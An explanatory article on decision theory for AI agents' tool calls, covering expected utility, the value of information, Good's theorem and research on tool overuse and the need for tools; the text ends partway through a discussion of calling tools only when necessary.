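# When an AI agent should call a tool: expected utility, cost and the limits of rational choice

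## What a tool call is, and the rule of expected utility

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. On its own, it can use only what it learned in training and the text it has been given, so it cannot look up today's weather or send an email. Developers therefore connect it to tools such as search engines, calculators, databases, payment systems and sometimes a person who can answer questions. A tool call is a request the model sends to one of these tools, to get information back or to change something in the world. An AI agent is a system in which a language model makes tool calls repeatedly, choosing each one as it goes, to finish a task for somebody.

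Each tool call takes time and usually money, and some calls leave the agent worse off. So at every step the agent has to choose between calling a tool and continuing with what it has. One line of research treats this choice as a problem in decision theory, the study of rational choice under uncertainty, and concludes that the agent should call a tool when the expected gain exceeds the cost.

### From language model to agent

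The model itself never runs a tool. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains to developers, the model writes a structured request, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back into the conversation. OpenAI's *Function calling* breaks the process into five steps, with a question about the weather in Paris as the example:

1. The developer's application sends the model the question, along with a list of available tools and the arguments each one takes.
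2. The model replies with a request for the weather tool, giving Paris as the location.
3. The application runs the lookup.
4. The application sends the result (25 degrees) back to the model, together with everything that came before.
5. The model writes its answer, or requests another call.

The system becomes an agent when the developer puts these steps in a loop. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* describes a loop that runs until the model replies without requesting a tool, or until another exit condition is met, such as an error or a maximum number of turns. For a few tools, including web search, Anthropic runs the loop on its own servers, and the model may search several times before the developer's program receives anything.

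Step 4 adds whatever the tool returns to the text from which the model writes its answer. A useless search result therefore wastes the resources spent on the search and can also make the answer worse.

### Calls that read and calls that change things

OpenAI's documentation gives a weather lookup and a refund for a lost order as examples of tools. The lookup is an information-gathering call, which reads data without changing anything outside the agent. The refund is a state-changing call because it transfers money. An information-gathering call is worth making only for its effect on what the agent does afterwards, while the refund may itself be the purpose of the task.

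In 1994, the cognitive scientists David Kirsh and Paul Maglio made a similar distinction between epistemic actions, which improve the basis for a later choice, and pragmatic actions, which advance the task directly. Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2026) adopt this distinction in *Before Agents Decide*. Someone solving a Rubik's Cube takes an epistemic action when they rotate the whole cube to see a hidden side, and a pragmatic action when they twist one face.

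Kirsh and Maglio's terms match the read/change distinction closely but not exactly, because they sort actions by purpose, while the read/change distinction sorts calls by effect. An agent can change things in order to learn. Liu and colleagues mention ScienceWorld, a simulated laboratory where an agent finds out whether a material conducts electricity by building a circuit with it. Building the circuit has an epistemic purpose, but it also changes the laboratory.

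A tool's effect is the better guide to what can go wrong, and working software already uses it. Under the Model Context Protocol (2026), a shared standard for connecting models to tools, a provider can label a tool read-only, and the program running the agent may then skip asking the user to confirm. The standard treats an unlabeled tool as one that may change or destroy things. The labels are only hints, though, because a dishonest provider can label a tool read-only even if it deletes files.

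### Expected utility

A probability is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how likely an outcome is. A utility is a number that measures how good the outcome is by the standards of whoever is choosing. The expected utility of an option is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

*Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the standard example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. With the umbrella, the walker stays dry but has to carry it, rain or not, which is worth 5. Without it, the walker gets wet (worth 0) with probability 0.6 and stays dry with no umbrella to carry (worth 10) with probability 0.4. Leaving the umbrella behind has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, which is less than 5, so the walker should take it.

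Now suppose the three outcomes are worth 4, 2 and 8 instead. The walker still ranks them in the same order, but leaving the umbrella at home now has an expected utility of 4.4, against 4 for taking it, so leaving it becomes the better choice. The decision depends on how far apart the outcomes are in value, as well as on their order. Similarly, knowing that right answers beat wrong ones and cheap answers beat expensive ones doesn't much help an agent decide whether to search until somebody has set how much money a right answer is worth.

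Why take the average, rather than guard against the worst case, say? One argument appeals to the long run. Someone who takes the same gamble many times will almost certainly end up with an average result close to its expected utility. That suits an agent answering thousands of similar questions, and does little for a decision that comes up once. The more influential argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out in detail, starts from preferences. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern considered choices between lotteries, meaning options whose outcomes have known chances, and laid down four conditions:

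- Completeness: the chooser can compare any two options.
- Transitivity: someone who ranks B at least as high as A, and C at least as high as B, ranks C at least as high as A.
- Continuity: for any middling option, some gamble between a better one and a worse one is exactly as good.
- Independence: mixing the same third option, in the same proportion, into both sides of a comparison does not reverse it.

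They proved that a person's preferences meet all four conditions exactly when the person can be represented as maximising the expected value of some utility function. There are also separate arguments for the conditions. For instance, a person with circular preferences would accept a series of trades that ends where it began, minus a fee, and could go on paying the fee indefinitely. In 1954, Leonard Savage extended the approach to choices where the probabilities are not given, and showed that sufficiently consistent preferences determine a set of probabilities as well as the utilities. An AI agent needs Savage's version because it isn't given the probability that a search will help.

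Some people reject the conditions, especially independence. The economist Maurice Allais pointed to choices like these. Offered either $2,400 for certain or a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing, many people take the certain money. When the 66% chance of $2,400 that both options share becomes a 66% chance of nothing, many of them switch to the gamble for $2,500. No utility function can produce both choices, but the people making them do not seem foolish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), an entry on rivals to the theory, lists risk-aversion among four major challenges to it, along with infinite values, goods that resist comparison and imprecise probabilities. It still describes expected utility as the prevailing account of how to pursue one's ends. The dispute hardly matters for a low-stakes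 web search, but it might for a call that could empty a bank account.

### The calling rule

*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) applies expected utility to the simplest version of the problem, in which an agent can either answer a question from memory or call a tool and then answer. A right answer earns a reward R, and a wrong one earns nothing. Each option has a cost C, which might be measured in seconds, calls or tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write, and that providers charge for). A cost weight, λ, converts C into the same units as the reward.

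Write P(tool) for the chance of a right answer with the call and P(alone) for the chance without it. The two expected utilities are:

With the call: P(tool) × R − λ × C(tool)

Without it: P(alone) × R − λ × C(alone)

The agent should call if and only if the first quantity is larger. Collecting the rewards on one side and the costs on the other gives:

[P(tool) − P(alone)] × R > λ × [C(tool) − C(alone)]

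The left-hand side is the gain, the expected task value with the call minus the expected task value without it, before any cost. The right-hand side is the extra cost in the same units. This is the calling rule: call the tool if and only if the gain exceeds the cost. Dividing both sides by R gives the form in which Zeng and colleagues state it:

P(tool) − P(alone) > (λ / R) × [C(tool) − C(alone)]

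A tool call is justified only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than λ/R times the extra cost. The ratio λ/R is the improvement in accuracy that the agent must get for each unit of cost. This required improvement shrinks when a right answer matters more, because R goes up, and grows when users mind waiting more, because λ goes up. If λ is zero, any improvement justifies a call.

Take an agent that is right with probability 0.70 alone and 0.85 with the tool. A right answer is worth 1 and the call costs 0.05. The gain is 0.15 and the net gain, after the cost, is 0.10, so the agent should call. Over 1,000 such questions, calling every time produces about 850 right answers instead of 700. The extra 150 are worth 150, the calls cost 50, and 100 is left over. Changing a single number can reverse the result:

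| Case | Right alone | Right with tool | Worth of a right answer | Gain | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | 0.70 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Agent already knows more | 0.82 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.05 | −0.02 |
| Question matters less | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.05 | −0.02 |
| Call is expensive | 0.70 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.20 | −0.05 |

Anthropic gives developers similar but rougher advice. It recommends against using tools for summaries, translation and general knowledge, where they add almost nothing, and for trivial replies, where an extra round trip can take longer than the work itself.

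The 0.15 is a difference between two averages, so it can hide calls that do harm. In every 100 questions, the tool might correct 20 that the agent would have got wrong and spoil 5 that it would have got right. Most of the models that Zeng and colleagues tested did worse on easy arithmetic questions once they had a tool available. The 0.15 also can't be measured from a single run, because the agent either made the call or skipped it, and the record contains only the outcome of that choice. *ToolGate* (2026) describes a filter that decides whether to allow a call that an agent has proposed. Ideally, the filter would use this same difference in probability, but it has to rely on a trained proxy.

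Other researchers state much the same rule. Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a controller, separate from the language model, that tracks probabilities and triggers another call only when the expected improvement outweighs the cost. Liu and colleagues' version covers any number of information-gathering actions, plus the option of committing now at no cost, and the agent picks the option with the highest value minus cost. They warn that the rule can rank only the options a developer has provided. An agent that can only search cannot decide to run an experiment, however good its estimates are.

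### What agents should do, what they do, and how to improve them

The calling rule is normative, meaning that it sets a standard for what an agent should do. What agents actually do is a descriptive question, and how to bring their behaviour closer to the standard is a prescriptive one. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) organise their study of tool calls, *To Call or Not to Call*, around all three questions, within a framework of need, utility and affordability. For the normative question, they run each model on the same tasks once without the tool and once with the tool compulsory, and compare the scores. For the descriptive question, they let the model decide whether to call the tool and record what it does. For the prescriptive question, they train small predictors on the model's internal activity to improve the decision.

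People depart from expected utility in many ordinary situations, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, that does not settle whether they should follow it. The same goes for language models. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) takes minimising expected loss (utility with the sign reversed) as the standard and treats whether models meet it as a question for experiment.

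Behaviour alone is poor evidence on that point, because one choice can fit several combinations of beliefs and values. Suppose the agent in the basic example answers without calling. It may estimate its chance of being right without the call at 0.82, which makes the apparent gain 0.03. Or it may have the probabilities right and treat the call as costing 0.20. The behaviour is the same in both cases, but the first agent needs better calibration, meaning closer agreement between the probabilities it states and how often the events happen, while the second needs a different cost weight. This is why the revealed-preferences study, which uses medical cases, separately asks the model for the probability that the patient has the condition.

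Developers can improve an agent without making it calculate expected utility. OpenAI advises them to state in the model's instructions when to use each tool and when not to. Papamarkou and colleagues concede that such prompting works well for short tasks with low stakes, and that there is little evidence so far that the lack of explicit probabilities holds these agents back. They expect explicit calculation to become worthwhile as tasks get longer and mistakes more serious. That is plausible, but the designs they offer are only starting points.

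Whether a developer builds the rule into an agent or only uses it to judge one, its two-option form assumes that the agent knows both probabilities, that every answer is either right or wrong, and that all right answers are worth the same. It assumes that costs can be converted into units of task value and that everyone agrees whose values count. It also assumes that no further calls will follow, that deciding whether to call uses no resources, and that the call needs nobody's permission and has no effects beyond its answer and its cost.

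## How much information from a tool is worth

In the basic example, the tool raised the agent's chance of a right answer from 0.70 to 0.85. Decision theorists can calculate such a number before the call from what the agent already believes and how reliable the tool is. For a call that gathers information, they calculate the value of information, which is how much the observation should improve the agent's best choice on average.

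### Perfect and imperfect information

Ronald Howard, one of the founders of decision analysis, explained how to calculate what perfect information is worth in "Information Value Theory" (1966). He supposed that a clairvoyant could reveal an uncertain fact before the decision.

Write s for a possible state of the world, a for an option, P(s) for the probability of the state and U(a, s) for the utility of the option in that state. An agent that has to choose without further information can expect:

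V = maxₐ Σₛ P(s) × U(a, s)

The symbol Σₛ means "add up over all the states", and maxₐ means "use the option that makes this largest". The agent has to pick one option and live with it in every state. With a clairvoyant's help, it could pick the best option for each state separately, so the value of perfect information is:

Σₛ P(s) × maxₐ U(a, s) − V

Suppose the answer to a question is either A or B, the agent gives A a probability of 0.70, and a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. On its own, the agent should answer A, which has an expected value of 0.70. With the clairvoyant, it would always be right, which is worth 1. Perfect information is therefore worth 0.30, and no tool can be worth more. If a call costs 0.35, the agent can rule it out without knowing the tool's accuracy.

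Howard's example was a company bidding for a contract that goes to the lowest bidder. The company doesn't know what the work will cost (anything from 0 to 1, all equally likely) or what the lowest rival bid will be (anything from 0 to 2, all equally likely). Learning its own cost in advance is worth about 0.01 to the company, and learning the rival bid is worth about 0.28. Both are uncertain, but the rival bid has far more effect on what the company should do. Howard concluded that we can't work out what information is worth from probabilities alone, because its value also depends on the consequences of the decision.

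Most tools are fallible. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer had already worked out the value of imperfect evidence, such as a statistical sample, in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961). Write r for a report the tool might return, and P(s | r) for the probability of a state after that report. The value of imperfect information is:

Σᵣ P(r) × maxₐ Σₛ P(s | r) × U(a, s) − V

The agent averages over the possible reports because it has to decide whether to call before it knows which one it will get.

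### Where the 0.85 comes from

Suppose the tool reports the truth 85% of the time, whichever answer is right. There are four possible combinations of truth and report:

| | Answer is A | Answer is B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool reports A | 0.70 × 0.85 = 0.595 | 0.30 × 0.15 = 0.045 | 0.640 |
| Tool reports B | 0.70 × 0.15 = 0.105 | 0.30 × 0.85 = 0.255 | 0.360 |

By Bayes' rule, the agent's new probability of A after a report is the probability of A and the report together, divided by the total probability of the report. If the tool reports A, the probability of A rises to 0.595 / 0.640, or about 0.93. If the tool reports B, it falls to 0.105 / 0.360, or about 0.29, so B becomes the better answer, with a probability of about 0.71.

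The agent should therefore follow the report either way, which gives it a 0.595 + 0.255 = 0.85 probability of being right. Without the tool, that probability would be 0.70, so the report is worth 0.15, half as much as perfect information. Over 1,000 such questions, the tool should correct about 255 wrong answers and spoil about 105 right ones.

### When a report cannot change the choice

Now suppose the agent starts out 90% sure of A. A report of A raises this to 0.98, and a report of B lowers it to 0.135 / 0.220, or about 0.61. A is the better answer in either case, so the agent should choose it whatever the tool reports, and will be right 90% of the time with or without the call. The report is therefore worth nothing, and the agent shouldn't use any resources to get it.

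An agent that copies the tool's answer is right only when the tool is right, so its accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.85. In 1,000 questions, it fixes about 85 mistakes and introduces about 135.

When there are two possible answers, as here, and the tool is equally accurate for both, the tool's report is worth q − p if that is positive and zero otherwise, where p is the probability the agent gives its favoured answer and q is the probability that the tool is right. Always copying the tool's answer changes the agent's accuracy by q − p even when that is negative, so an agent that does this becomes less accurate whenever q is below p.

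These values also depend on what else the agent can do, and letting it ask a person can make its search engine more valuable. Suppose passing the question to a person has a guaranteed utility of 0.84, after allowing for the delay. An agent that is 90% sure of A still wouldn't ask the person before searching. But after a report of B, its confidence in A is only 0.61, and asking the person becomes the best option. Its expected utility with the tool is now 0.765 + 0.220 × 0.84, or about 0.95, so a report that was worth nothing is now worth 0.05.

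Extra options can also remove the value of information. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, points out that gathering evidence in effect adds the option of doing whatever the evidence favours. If the agent already has that option, the evidence adds nothing. For example, an agent might need to refund an order only if the parcel is lost. If the payment system accepts the instruction "refund this order if its status is lost", the agent gains nothing by looking up the status first.

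### Good's theorem

In these examples the report was sometimes worth nothing, but its value was never negative. The statistician I. J. Good proved in "On the Principle of Total Evidence" (1967) that the value of a free observation is never negative. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the history of the result. Good was responding to the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why someone betting on a horse should prefer a probability based on more evidence, when each probability is correct relative to its own evidence. Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in a note he never published, the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published closely related arguments in 1931, and Savage gave his own proof in 1954.

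The theorem has five main premises:

- The observation costs nothing.
- Making the observation changes nothing except what the agent knows.
- The agent updates by conditioning, meaning that its new probability for each state is its old probability for that state given the result.
- The agent then chooses the best option by its new probabilities.
- The best option is the one with the highest expected utility.

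Write E(a | r) for the expected utility of option a after report r. The proof then takes four steps:

1. The expected utility of an option now is the average of its expected utilities after each possible report, Σᵣ P(r) × E(a | r).
2. An agent that decides now has to choose one option for all the reports, so the most it can expect is maxₐ Σᵣ P(r) × E(a | r).
3. An agent that looks first can choose a different option after each report, so it can expect Σᵣ P(r) × maxₐ E(a | r).
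4. After each report, the best option is at least as good as the one the agent would have chosen in step 2. The average in step 3 is therefore at least as high as the one in step 2.

In the table above, the agent that decides now has to pick one column and add it up, which gives 0.70 for A and 0.30 for B. The agent that looks first can take the larger number in each row, which gives 0.595 + 0.255 = 0.85. The two agents do equally well only if one option is best after every report, as happened when the agent was 90% sure.

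The guarantee holds only on average. A true and free observation can still lead to a worse outcome, so one bad answer after a search doesn't show that the search was a mistake. In Pettigrew's example, someone thinks sun, wind and rain are equally likely. Staying in is worth 8, and going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain. Going out has an expected utility of 7, so this person would stay in. If they learn that it isn't raining, the expected utility of going out rises to 10 and they go. If it is windy, they then get 6 instead of 8. Averaged over all three kinds of weather, finding out whether it is raining still raises their expected utility from 8 to about 9.3.

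### Costs and side effects

The premise that the observation is free almost never holds for a tool call, but it is the easiest premise to drop. Pettigrew notes that the agent can subtract the cost from the utility of each outcome, even when the cost differs between states. The net value of the call can then be negative, so the agent uses the calling rule to decide whether to make it.

The premise that observing changes nothing else is less secure. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz describes a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography, who prefers the novel for its suspense. A free plot summary would reveal the villain but spoil the novel, so the reader does better to choose without it. Tool calls can have side effects too. A formal credit check can lower the borrower's score, and Liu and colleagues warn that when one agent probes another, the probing may change the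 behaviour it was meant to reveal.

Schwarz also describes stranger cases, in which somebody has predicted what the agent will do. In one, a psychologist has worked out which of two boxes the agent would take if it had no evidence either way, and has put $1 in that box. The agent can read a note naming the box with the dollar, and it thinks the note is 90% likely to be correct. If it doesn't read the note, it is sure to get the dollar. If it does, it will take the box named in the note and can expect only $0.90. The proof fails at step 2 here, at least for an agent that judges each option by what it would cause. Without the note, such an agent values each box at $0.50, yet it knows it will get $1 from the one it chooses. This is far-fetched for people, but less so for language models, because anyone with a copy of a model can run it in advance to see what it does.

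A similar problem affects evidential decision theory, a version of expected utility in which the agent treats its own choice as evidence about the world. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor puts $1 million in a closed box only if she predicts that the agent will take that box alone and leave a second box, which holds $1,000. If the agent looks inside the closed box before choosing, it will take both boxes whatever it sees. The predictor will have foreseen this and left the closed box empty, so an evidential decision theorist should refuse to look. Pettigrew reports a 2024 theorem by Michael Nielsen showing that a family of causal decision theories are the only theories of this general type in which free information never hurts.

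### Taking a report at face value

An agent can update its beliefs incorrectly even when everything it learns is true. Pettigrew imagines a handkerchief that is equally likely to be rose, teal or ochre. Its owner will say "rose or teal" if it is rose or teal, and "teal or ochre" if it is ochre. The agent can then accept or decline a gamble that pays 3 if the handkerchief is teal and loses 2 if it isn't.

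Without asking, the agent should decline the gamble, because it loses a third of a unit on average. If the agent asks and takes the answer at face value, it will give teal a probability of one half after either answer and accept the gamble every time. Asking therefore leaves it worse off by a third of a unit on average, even though both answers are true and free.

The agent could have avoided this by also considering why it got the answer it did. The owner says "teal or ochre" only when the handkerchief is ochre, so an agent that knows this will decline the gamble after that answer and accept it after "rose or teal". It then gains a third of a unit on average. Pettigrew cites a general result by Miriam Schoenfield (2017) that, in cases like this, the best policy is to condition on having received the evidence rather than on the evidence itself.

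This matters for tools because a tool's report can be false as well as vague. The agent learns from a search that the tool reported B, not that B is true. If it keeps the two apart and knows how often the tool is wrong, Good's theorem still applies, even when the tool is biased. For example, if a shop's search tool lists a product's defects only when they are minor and returns nothing when they are serious, an agent that knows this can learn a good deal from an empty result.

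A tool call can lead an agent to a worse choice even if the agent updates correctly on the result. For example, a developer might instruct a model always to answer from the search results. If the search reports B, the model could correctly work out that A still has a probability of 0.61, but answer B because of the instruction. An agent that can foresee this would do better to skip the call, even when it is free.

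### Agents that weigh risk

Philosophers have argued most about the final premise, that the best option is the one with the highest expected utility. Step 1 of the proof depends on it. Savage defended a closely related idea, the sure-thing principle: if someone would prefer one option to another whatever the answer to a question turned out to be, they should prefer it before they know the answer. The Allais choices violate this principle, and theories that allow for those choices lose the guarantee about free information.

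Pettigrew lists Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility among these theories. The agent starts with the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a function of the chance of doing at least that well. A cautious agent might square the chance. It would then value a 0.70 chance of getting 1, and otherwise nothing, at 0.49 instead of 0.70.

Take the agent that gives A a probability of 0.70, with the 85% tool available for free and a person who can take over the question for a certain 0.84. Without the tool, a cautious agent of this kind passes the question on. With the tool, it would answer A after a report of A, because its confidence of 0.93 counts as 0.864, and it would pass the question on after a report of B. Seen in advance, that plan has a 0.045 chance of a wrong answer, a 0.36 chance of 0.84 and a 0.595 chance of 1. Its risk-weighted value is:

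0.955² × 0.84 + 0.595² × 0.16 ≈ 0.82

This is less than 0.84, so the agent should turn down the free report. By expected utility, however, the same plan is worth about 0.90, so the agent should accept it.

Buchak (2010), in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering*, accepts that refusing evidence can be rational. In Buchak's account, looking for more evidence is a mistake when the possible gains from good evidence don't make up for the risk of misleading evidence. Defenders of expected utility can reply that a theory is flawed if it implies that people should sometimes pay to stay ignorant. Another reply is to separate good decisions from accurate beliefs. Graham Oddie proved in 1997 that gathering evidence never lowers the expected accuracy of an agent's beliefs, so an agent might have a practical reason to avoid evidence and still have a reason to want it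 as an inquirer. But Buchak argues that the same cases undermine one of the arguments for seeking evidence for the sake of accuracy.

The long-run argument for expected utility also counts against caution here, because an agent that refused the free report on 1,000 questions like this one would give up about 57 units of value, and the total would vary little.

### Agents without exact probabilities

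An agent that can't settle on a single probability can keep a range of them and choose the option with the best worst case, a rule called Γ-maximin (gamma-maximin). Pettigrew uses an urn devised by Daniel Ellsberg to show how this rule can conflict with the value of information. The urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. The agent can bet on "yellow or black", which has a 2/3 chance of winning, or on "yellow or red", whose chance could be as low as 1/3. Under Γ-maximin, the agent should bet on "yellow or black".

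Now suppose the agent can learn, for free, whether the ball is yellow. If it is, both bets win. Otherwise, the agent has to choose between black and red. The chance of black could now be as low as zero, while the chance of red is at least 1/3, so the agent switches to the bet that includes red. The agent can predict that looking will leave it with the bet it currently likes less, so it should refuse the information, and even pay a little to avoid it.

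In "Can Free Evidence Be Bad?" (2016), Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele defend imprecise probabilities and argue that the severity of this conflict depends on the decision rule. Under Γ-maximin, the agent has to avoid the information in cases like the urn. More permissive rules allow any option that comes out best under at least one of the probabilities in the range, and an agent following one may refuse the information but doesn't have to. Bradley and Steele prefer theories that merely permit avoiding free evidence to theories that require it. The permissive theories make the conflict less severe, but they still lack the guarantee Good offered, because an agent may rationally turn down free information.

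Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld examined the same question in "Is Ignorance Bliss?" (2008). They found that an expected-utility maximiser with a single, ordinary probability distribution would never pay to avoid free information, but that an agent using the worst-case rule might. They also found that an expected-utility maximiser might do so if its probabilities add up properly over finitely many possibilities but not over infinitely many.

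Suppose someone picks two whole numbers, with every number equally likely. Before seeing either, the agent thinks each is equally likely to be the larger. After seeing the first, whatever it is, the agent is certain that the second is larger, because only finitely many numbers are smaller than the first. It would then pay $0.90 for a bet that returns $1 if the second number is larger. Before looking, it values that bet at $0.50 and knows that looking would make it willing to pay $0.90, so it prefers not to look. This exception requires infinitely many possible observations. A tool that returns a limited amount of text can produce only finitely many reports, so the exception shouldn't arise for an AI agent in practice.

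### When a model reads a result and answers worse

Some language models answer worse after using a tool, even ignoring the cost of the call. The premise that usually fails is that the agent updates by conditioning. An agent that is 90% sure of A and treats a report of B as conclusive has updated much too far, because conditioning would leave A at 61%. The premise also fails when a model changes a correct answer after reading an irrelevant page, because conditioning on irrelevant information doesn't change any probabilities.

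A model can also do worse with a tool while meeting all five premises. Good's theorem guarantees an improvement in expected utility only as calculated from the agent's own probabilities, which can be wrong. Suppose the agent is right to be 90% sure of A, but believes the tool is 95% accurate when it is really 85% accurate. If the tool reports B, the agent correctly calculates from these numbers that A has a probability of only 0.32, and switches to B. It expects to be right 95% of the time but is right 85% of the time, compared with 90% if it had ignored the tool. The agent's reasoning is sound, but it needs a better-calibrated estimate of the tool's accuracy.

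Developers can try to tell these failures apart by asking the model for its probabilities before and after the report, and for its estimate of the tool's accuracy. If the model gives A a probability of 0.61 after the report but answers B, the error is in its choice. If it gives A a probability of 0.32, it either updated incorrectly or misjudged the tool, and its accuracy estimate helps to show which.

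The gain in the calling rule can be negative, while the value of information can't, because the gain depends on what the agent will actually do with the result and the value of information assumes that the agent makes the best use of it. If the agent already chooses as well as it can without the tool, the gain can't exceed the value of information. Liu and colleagues therefore define the value of evidence relative to a particular agent, so a call that only rearranges data the agent already has, such as sorting a table, can have value. The same call would have no value to an ideal reasoner, who would already have seen the pattern.

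### When one tool is better than another for every decision

Some tools can be ranked without knowing which decisions they will serve. Hosiasson's 1931 paper contains an early result of this kind. If one source reveals everything that another does and more, at the same cost, an ideal agent can expect to do at least as well with the first. For example, an agent that can learn the temperature in both Baltimore and Boston can expect to do at least as well as one that can learn only the temperature in Baltimore.

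The statistician David Blackwell extended the idea to noisy sources in 1951. He proved that one source is at least as good as another for every decision, whatever the agent believes beforehand, exactly when someone could imitate the second source by adding random noise to the first. For example, reversing one report in seven at random turns an 85% accurate tool into a 75% accurate one, so the 85% tool is at least as good for every decision. Like Good's theorem, this assumes that the agent makes the best use of what it reads. A language model may do better with a less informative tool if the more informative one returns pages of distracting text.

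Many pairs of tools can't be ranked in this way. Compare the 85% tool with one that searches for proof of B. If the answer is B, the second tool finds the proof and reports B half the time, and otherwise it reports A. If the answer is A, it always reports A. The value of each tool depends on how sure the agent was beforehand:

| Probability of A before the call | Value of the 85% tool | Value of the proof-finding tool |
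|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0.05 |

A developer who tested both tools only on questions where the agent starts at 0.70 would find them equally good. An agent that knows less should use the 85% tool. An agent that is already 90% sure of A gains nothing from the 85% tool but can still benefit from the other, because its reports of B are conclusive.

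## Needing a tool and gaining from one

The 85% tool was worth 0.15 to an agent that was 70% sure of its answer and nothing to one that was 90% sure. But an agent's uncertainty doesn't by itself determine how much a tool would help. The tool available to an unsure agent may be useless, and a call may be well worth making even when the agent is nearly certain. Researchers disagree about whether the decision should depend on the agent's need for help or on the benefit of the particular call.

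### Need, utility and affordability

Wu and colleagues define need, utility and affordability in terms of a model's scores, which run from 0 to 1. For a paragraph about a person or a company, for example, the score is the share of its factual claims that are correct. The three definitions are:

- Need: the model needs help if its score without the tool falls below a level that counts as good enough.
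- Utility: the score with the tool minus the score without it. This is the gain in the calling rule, measured in points of score.
- Affordability: whether the gain justifies the cost of the call. An agent that can make only a few calls should spend them on the tasks with the largest gains.

Suppose a model writes a paragraph containing 20 claims, of which 17 are correct, so it scores 0.85. No tool can raise the score above 1, so the gain can be at most 0.15. In general:

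gain = score with the tool − score without it ≤ 1 − score without it

The score can't fall below 0 either, so a call can lower this model's score by as much as 0.85. The higher a model scores without a tool, the less a call can raise its score and the more it can lower it.

Wu and colleagues summarise this by saying that need is an upper bound on utility. This holds only if "need" means the distance from a perfect score. If need is instead a yes-or-no matter and 0.80 counts as good enough, the model that scores 0.85 doesn't need help but could still gain up to 0.15.

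This ambiguity affects when the model should call a tool. Wu and colleagues say in one place that a model should call a tool only when it both needs help and can benefit, and in another that it should call when the tool improves its score. Suppose a search would raise the paragraph from 17 to 19 correct claims out of 20. The model has no need by the 0.80 standard, but it would gain 0.10, so it should search under the second statement but not the first. When Wu and colleagues allocate a limited number of calls, they rank the tasks by gain alone, which is consistent with the calling rule.

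Like the value of perfect information, the bound can rule out a call before the agent knows anything about the tool. A low chance of being right leaves room for a large gain, but it doesn't justify a call by itself because the tool may not provide that gain.

### What need and gain depend on

Whether a model needs a tool depends only on the model and the task. Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask*, had two sizes of the same model answer each question five times without tools, and counted the questions each got wrong every time. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining two facts, the smaller model got 84% wrong every time and the larger one 76%. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the figures were 8% and 3%.

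Gain depends on the tool as well. In another test, Kumar and colleagues forced a model they had trained to call a search tool on 200 questions that the original model could sometimes answer alone. They then changed what the tool returned:

| What the tool returned | Larger model's accuracy | Smaller model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Normal search results | 85.5% | 77.5% |
| Nothing | 83.0% | 74.0% |
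| A passage about something else | 79.5% | 71.5% |
| Garbled text | 78.0% | 69.5% |

The models and questions stayed the same, so the need did too, but the gain varied by about 8 points.

These models had learned to discard useless results, but plausible false results can do more damage. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) tested 14 models on deliberately corrupted output from three tools: a web search, a code runner and a second language model. The models adopted 68% of the false search results, and often abandoned answers they had got right without the tool.

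Chen, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement*, sort questions by whether a model can answer them with and without tools:

| | Can answer without the tool | Can't answer without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Can answer with the tool | Call is redundant | Call is necessary and helps |
| Can't answer with the tool | Call does harm | Call is useless |

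A test of need separates the two columns but does not distinguish between the two boxes on the right, and only the upper one justifies a call.

The columns also depend on what "can answer" means. Chen and colleagues count a question as within the model's knowledge if at least one of several attempts succeeds, and Kumar and colleagues do the same with five attempts. A model with a 0.20 chance of being right on each attempt will succeed at least once in five attempts about 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). Most such questions would therefore count as not needing a tool, even if the tool would raise the model's chance to 0.90.

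A model doesn't always gain the most from a tool on the tasks where it needs one most. Zeng and colleagues estimated a model's unaided accuracy on individual mathematics problems, using 1,024 attempts at each, and then let it use a Python interpreter. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, improved most on problems that it solved 20% to 40% of the time alone, rather than on those it almost never solved. This was partly because it often didn't call the tool on the hardest problems.

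### The case for calling only when necessary

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agent Should Invoke External Tools ONLY When Epistemically Necessary* that an agent should call a tool if and only if it can't reliably complete the task by reasoning about what it already has. In their example, two agents are asked whether Giuseppe Verdi and Ambroise Thomas were both opera composers. One looks up each man and the other answers from memory. Both answer correctly, but Wang and colleagues consider the first agent's behaviour a failure. Their argument has four main premises.

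A model's **knowledge boundary** separates the tasks it can complete reliably by reasoning alone from all other tasks that are solvable in principle with suitable outside help. The boundary differs between models, so no single policy for using tools suits them all.

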